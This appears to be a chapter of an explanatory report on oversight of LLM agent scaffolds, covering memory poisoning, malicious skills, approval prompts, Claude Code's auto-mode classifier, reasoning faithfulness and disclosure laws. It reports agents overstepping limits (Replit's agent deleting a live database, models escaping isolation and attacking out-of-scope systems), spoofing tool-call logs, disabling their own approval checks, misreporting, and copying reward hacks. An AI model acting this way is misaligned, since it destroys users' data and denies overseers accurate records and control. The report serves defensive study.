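The study tested what makes this more or less likely, including signs that a source is socially credible, how the agent saves memories, and how much other material surrounds the false claim. The agent encounters the misleading content during ordinary background work, so no one needs to break into the user's computer for this to happen.

Skills give attackers a more direct route, because a skill is meant to instruct the agent. Security researchers at Cisco tested one third-party skill and found that it sent data out and inserted instructions without the user's knowledge. They also found that the skill repository did too little to screen submissions. Checking a tool once may not be enough either. Gertler and colleagues describe attacks in which a tool changes after someone approves it but is still trusted.

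Suppose an agent that can change its own scaffold edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a tool permission to write files, and then switches off the approval step for that tool. Each change might look minor, but together they remove most of the control over the agent. A persistent agent can make these changes weeks apart, so a person who reviews only the latest run could miss the pattern.

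### What the developers have changed

The first response to the heartbeat problem, a fix proposed on 16 February 2026, removed only idle wake-ups from the session's transcript, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*. A wake-up in which the agent did something could still leave outside text in the shared session.

Later versions label memories by origin. OpenClaw's *Provenance* lists four classes: the owner, the agent, untrusted sources and the system. The program stores the label separately from the text, so a web page doesn't become trusted by including a claim that it came from the user. After the agent receives a result from the network, everything it writes in the rest of that turn also counts as untrusted for memory. Dreaming removes untrusted material from the candidates for long-term memory before the model sees them.

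This should block many false claims, but it also blocks some true ones. If the agent looks up a laptop's warranty on the manufacturer's website, the answer is untrusted, so dreaming won't promote it to long-term memory. The developers acknowledge that the labels don't stop an agent from writing directly to a memory file with its ordinary tools.

If OpenClaw has recorded MEMORY.md as untrusted, it leaves the whole file out of the automatic context and logs a warning. This keeps a planted instruction away from the model, but it would also leave out a genuine rule in the same file, such as "never delete email without asking". A user who doesn't read the logs might not notice that the rule was missing.

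OpenClaw's developers advise users to enforce such rules with approval settings and sandboxing instead of relying on memory, which can record that an action needs approval but "does not enforce policy". When a command in a scheduled agent run needs approval, OpenClaw sends the request to the user and the run waits. If the user chooses "Always allow", later runs of that job can proceed without asking. Pressing Stop cancels the current run, but a recurring job keeps its next scheduled time unless the user disables or removes it.

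OpenClaw also has a command for removing bad memories. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, the program records which sessions many long-term memories came from. If a user tells it to forget a session, it deletes the memories traced to that session and the related search entries, and it doesn't automatically learn from that session again. When a memory combines several sessions, the command removes the whole entry, because the program doesn't separate the good part from the bad.

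The command can miss notes that the agent wrote directly, as well as paraphrases and copies held by other agents. Suppose an agent read a false claim that a shop had closed and paraphrased it in MEMORY.md. Forgetting the original session might not remove the paraphrase, and the agent could keep excluding the shop from its laptop searches.

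## What people can see and stop in each design

OpenClaw has a Stop button, and BabyAGI had none. The designs also differ in what record they keep, where an action can wait for approval and which limits the code enforces:

| Design | Record | Where an action can wait for approval | Limits in code | How a run stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAGI, first version | Task list and results, printed each round | Nowhere | None, though LangChain's version can cap the rounds | The user kills the process, or the cap ends it |
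| AutoGPT, 2023 | Thoughts, commands and results | Before each command, except in continuous mode | A fixed list of commands | The user types "n" or presses Ctrl+C, the model issues the finish command, or a limit ends it |
| Basic tool-use API | Whatever the developer's program saves | In the developer's program, before it runs a call | The functions the program offers and the checks it makes | The program sends no more requests |
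| mini-SWE-agent | The full history, exactly as the model received it | Nowhere in the basic loop | Steps and cost, plus a sandbox if the user adds one | The model prints the finishing phrase, or a limit ends it |
| Claude Code | Session history, and copies of files from before each edit | In Manual mode, before edits and most shell commands; in Auto mode, after repeated blocks | Permission rules and an optional sandbox | The model replies without a tool call, or the user interrupts |
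| OpenClaw | Conversations, memory files and logs | Before commands that the user's settings hold for approval | The tools each job may use; the sandbox is off by default | Stop ends the current run, and disabling the job prevents later ones |

Reflexion and Voyager are missing from the table because they ran on test problems and in games, where a bad action did little harm.

A record is useful only if the agent can't falsify it. Gertler and colleagues describe internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents shared techniques for spoofing tool calls, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. Investigators found small-scale spoofing in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Gertler and colleagues recommend storing an append-only log where the agent can't write and regularly comparing it with independent observations of the system.

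### Instructions and permissions

In Wang, Zhao and Ding's scheme, an instruction is part of the context that procedure C gives the model, while a permission check is part of procedure U, which carries out actions. An instruction such as "never delete a record" makes a deletion less likely but rarely impossible. If the model still requests one with probability q at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one request in n steps is

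1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the chance q of a forbidden request at each step is one in a thousand, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If U refuses every deletion, no forbidden deletion succeeds, whatever q is.

A refusal has to cover every route to the same result. An agent without a delete tool can still delete files if it has a shell. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A check in the scaffold blocked the attempt.

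The code that enforces limits can also have flaws. In the July 2026 tests, OpenAI's models got past the isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and some third-party systems. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments from a later evaluation, a production scaffold and system prompt cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems more than 100-fold. Because this setup combined code with instructions, we can't tell how much each contributed.

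### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where users create software by describing it. Replit's AI agent then deleted the app's live database, which, according to SaaStr, contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had repeated this in eleven all-caps warnings. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions not to proceed without human approval. But the freeze existed only as text, and SaaStr says Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze. The app used a single database for development and live data, and the agent could change it directly, so nothing prevented a bad command from altering live data.

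The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. SaaStr calls the agent's statement deception, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may simply have made up an answer. The agent's explanation that it "panicked" when queries came back empty may also be unreliable, because the model wrote it afterward, when Lemkin asked, and had just been wrong about the rollback.

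Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live data, better rollbacks and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

Separating the databases is the strongest of these changes because it doesn't depend on the model. Replit's *Production Databases* now states that the agent cannot modify the live database, but the agent can still change it indirectly. If the agent removes a column or table from the development database, Replit applies the same structural change to the live one when the user publishes the app. The user can test the change in a preview first, or restore the live database to an earlier point. Publishing is therefore the step where the user approves the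 change, and this protects the data only if the user notices what the new version removes.

### The argument from readable plans

People would need fewer limits in code if they could read an agent's intentions before it acted. In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that being able to read these intentions is a major advantage of agents such as AutoGPT, BabyAGI, Voyager and the inhabitants of the Generative Agents village. These agents store their goals, observations and plans as ordinary sentences, and the program gives each sentence its role by feeding it to the model at the right point.

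The argument compares such agents with systems that learn a goal from numerical rewards, which have three problems:

- The reward may not capture the goal. Researchers rewarded one system for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping it would learn to stack the brick on a blue one. It learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent can take the instruction "put the red brick on the blue one" and use common sense.
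- The system may learn the wrong goal from a good reward. One agent learned to open chests with keys, then went on collecting keys when it already had more than enough. A language agent can be told that keys are only a means.
- Nobody can easily read the system's reasons. A person, or a weaker model, can read a language agent's plan and block it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that humanity permanently loses control to advanced AI. Carlsmith multiplies four conditional probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones, that some systems encounter inputs that lead them to seek power, that this disempowers humanity, and that the result is an existential catastrophe.

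| | Harder to build safely | Seeks power | Disempowers humanity | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.95 | about 10% |
| Large reductions | 0.04 | 0.325 | 0.04 | 0.95 | about 0.05% |
| Modest reductions | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.95 | about 1.9% |

The two revised products are 1/200 and 1/5 the size of Carlsmith's. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the reductions to illustrate their view, so the figures show what would follow from the argument but don't independently support it.

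They also consider the objection that the model might have hidden goals of its own. They reply that the model doesn't know its output drives an agent, and that people could read any long-term plan it stored in memory. The first claim was already doubtful in 2023, since AutoGPT's prompt listed the commands the model could issue, and it is clearly false for models that companies train on agents' trajectories.

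How well people can predict an agent's next step from its written plan depends on how closely the agent follows the plan, which varies between scaffolds. BabyAGI's code runs the first task on the list, so a person who reads the list knows which task comes next. No code reads AutoGPT's plan, and the model in Claude Code can depart from its to-do list.

### Does the written reasoning drive the action?

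Some experiments support Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini here. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave two small Qwen models pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked, then swapped the models' written reasoning between them. Given the reasoning from the unlocked version, one model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and the other in 41 of 104, so the text influenced what the agents did. But when the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, the move changed in just one pair, so the models seemed to follow the conclusion and plan more than the individual facts.

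*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated but often failed to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. A person can therefore predict an agent's next action fairly well from its stated decision, but may expect a different action if they read only its reasoning.

Other evidence is less reassuring. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation, which found the model writing plausible steps towards an answer it already had. It also covers an experiment in which agents under heavy training pressure learned to cheat without revealing the intention in their reasoning. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the faithfulness of reasoning depends on the model and the task, and a text can look faithful while leaving out a key factor.

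Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini dismissed an early result of this kind partly because they thought a real agent wouldn't receive the biased hints that the researchers had put in the prompts. But real agents do receive such hints, for example when a user insists on a mistaken complaint or a web page contains a planted instruction.

Readable plans still help people predict what an agent will do and find where a run went wrong, but they are poor evidence that an action is safe. For a similar reason, Anthropic's Auto mode uses a classifier model that reviews actions before they run and sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but none of the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse at catching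 actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic adds that a separate monitor of the agent's reasoning can complement this check by catching harmful intent behind a harmless-looking action.

### How people use approval prompts

By default, AutoGPT asked for approval before every command, and Claude Code long did much the same. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have switched from checking each step to watching for problems.

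Anthropic interprets the change as a gradual build-up of trust. In the text that The Greek Courier reproduces as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it adds that some users may simply have been adjusting the product to suit them, since manual approval was then the default. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or a deadline as easily as from trust.

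By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that they were inattentive, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad. Their settings are better evidence of how closely they checked. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands, often ones that run a language such as Python, in which a program can do almost anything.

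Anthropic tested how attentively 1,053 paid testers reviewed prompts. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is good evidence that frequent prompts lead people to respond out of habit, but the exact rate may not apply elsewhere. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, and people may be more careful with their employer's database. The company that ran the test also sells the classifier. As Willison points out, the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

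Showing a user fewer prompts can catch more mistakes, even if the filter that selects them is imperfect. Suppose a scaffold asks about every action, and the tired user notices 5% of the dangerous ones. If it instead asks only about the actions a filter rates riskiest, the filter might miss 10% of dangerous actions, but a more alert user might notice 17% of the rest. The share caught would then rise to 0.9 × 0.17, or about 15%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to show that a guard sending 500 actions a day for review can produce worse oversight than one sending five. Human review is still a weak safeguard, since about 85% of dangerous actions go uncaught even in the better case of the first example.

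Prompts also often lack the information a person needs to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them first. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

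### What Auto mode checks

In auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files without a check by the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because the user can review and undo those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and new sub-agents go to the classifier unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule. The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

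Sub-agents need extra checks because a request from the main agent looks to them like a user's instruction. If the main agent exceeded its orders and told a sub-agent to delete old code branches, the deletion would seem authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It then reviews the sub-agent's actions when the work comes back.

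In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

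Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with Auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reviewing plans and results instead of steps

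Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This may be partly because plans raise matters of taste, but a plan is also easier to judge than a line of shell code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command, rather than a richer display such as a plan or a comparison of a file before and after an edit.

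A person who sees the whole task can also notice harm that no single step shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that judging an action may require information from outside it. Suppose an agent reads a shop's customer list and later emails a file to a supplier. A person might reasonably approve each step separately without noticing that the file contains the customers' addresses.

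Reviewing results afterward works best when the user can undo them. A programmer can reject a bad edit the next morning but can't take back a payment or an email as easily, so those actions need approval beforehand, even if the user reviews everything else later.

How carefully people need to review results also depends on the scaffold. In Vats and Golev's experiment, OpenHands accepted a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of 100 attempts, while Goose and OpenCode never did. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A team that switches from Goose to OpenHands may have to check finished work more carefully, even if the success rate barely changes.

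### When agents copy each other's cheating

Agents that share their work can spread a shortcut faster than people can review it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told the agent not to treat test inputs specially and to report a task it couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing the wrong answer into its code.

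Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The rates below come from several of them:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A shared record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always as rejected | 34% |

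The label had a large effect. In one experiment, just telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this. But agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that they learned from the record how to cheat as well as that cheating was allowed.

Models differed widely. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The 94% is not an estimate for ordinary teams, because honest work could never pass in these tasks and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. On real tasks an agent can usually succeed without cheating, though agents working alone have taken shortcuts there too, such as fetching published fixes for SWE-bench.

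The results matter for scaffolds that pass work between agents. If such a scaffold marks code as accepted because it passes the visible tests, the label may encourage every agent that reads the record to copy a cheat. Vaid suggests running hidden tests before applying the label. Voyager's library has the same weakness, since a program that the critic wrongly approves becomes an example for later tasks.

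How the scaffold hands work over also matters, because giving a fresh agent only short notes removed most of the effect of an earlier accepted cheat. When the same conversation continued to a new problem, 70% of the agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

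Warnings worked best early, before the record had marked the cheat as accepted. After an honest agent posted a message about the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already marked the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, cheating on the first problem rose to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and to 12% when they posted warnings. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where every agent followed the rule.

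Agents may also notice cheating but be unable to stop it. tbreak summarises a study of about 100 agents that wrote mathematical proofs and shared a library. They had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Its trick spread through the library and helped clear the other 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but the scaffold had no tool for removing an accepted proof. To stop the cheating, the agents would have needed a way to withdraw a result or alert a person who could.

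### What developers disclose and what the law requires

Outsiders often can't tell which of these controls a product has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents, including their autonomy, control and safety. The index's website lists no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no public information about outside testing. Only four agents have published safety documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

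The news site ZDNET, quoted in beSpacific's *MIT – AI agents are fast, loose and out of control*, reports that many AI agents have no documented way to be shut down if they misbehave. For many business agents, public information doesn't show whether anyone can monitor individual runs. Some of these controls may exist without public documentation, but a buyer can't count on them.

Responsibility is also hard to assign, because one company often supplies the model and another the scaffold. The AI Agent Index says this layering makes agents difficult to evaluate. For example, a safety test of the model alone wouldn't reveal that a scaffold had given the model access to a live database.

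Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record for scaffolds. It would cover what the developer released, which parts can change, what settings applied when a run began, what changed during the run, who requested and who authorised each change, and how the run ended. Claude Code's logs allow a partial reconstruction of this record, but Claude Code doesn't produce one in this form. No law requires such a record, so Gertler and colleagues expect pressure to produce one to come mainly from leaderboards and large buyers.

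The legal duties that Gertler and colleagues list concern documentation, logging and reporting, and none is a general requirement that a person approve an agent's actions. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems and, under Article 12, automatic logs of events over a system's lifetime. An agent that compares laptops would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 12 wouldn't require its developer to keep a log. A 2026 Colorado law, SB 26-189, requires documentation from developers of automated systems that materially influence consequential decisions about people. South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's SB 53 include transparency or reporting duties.
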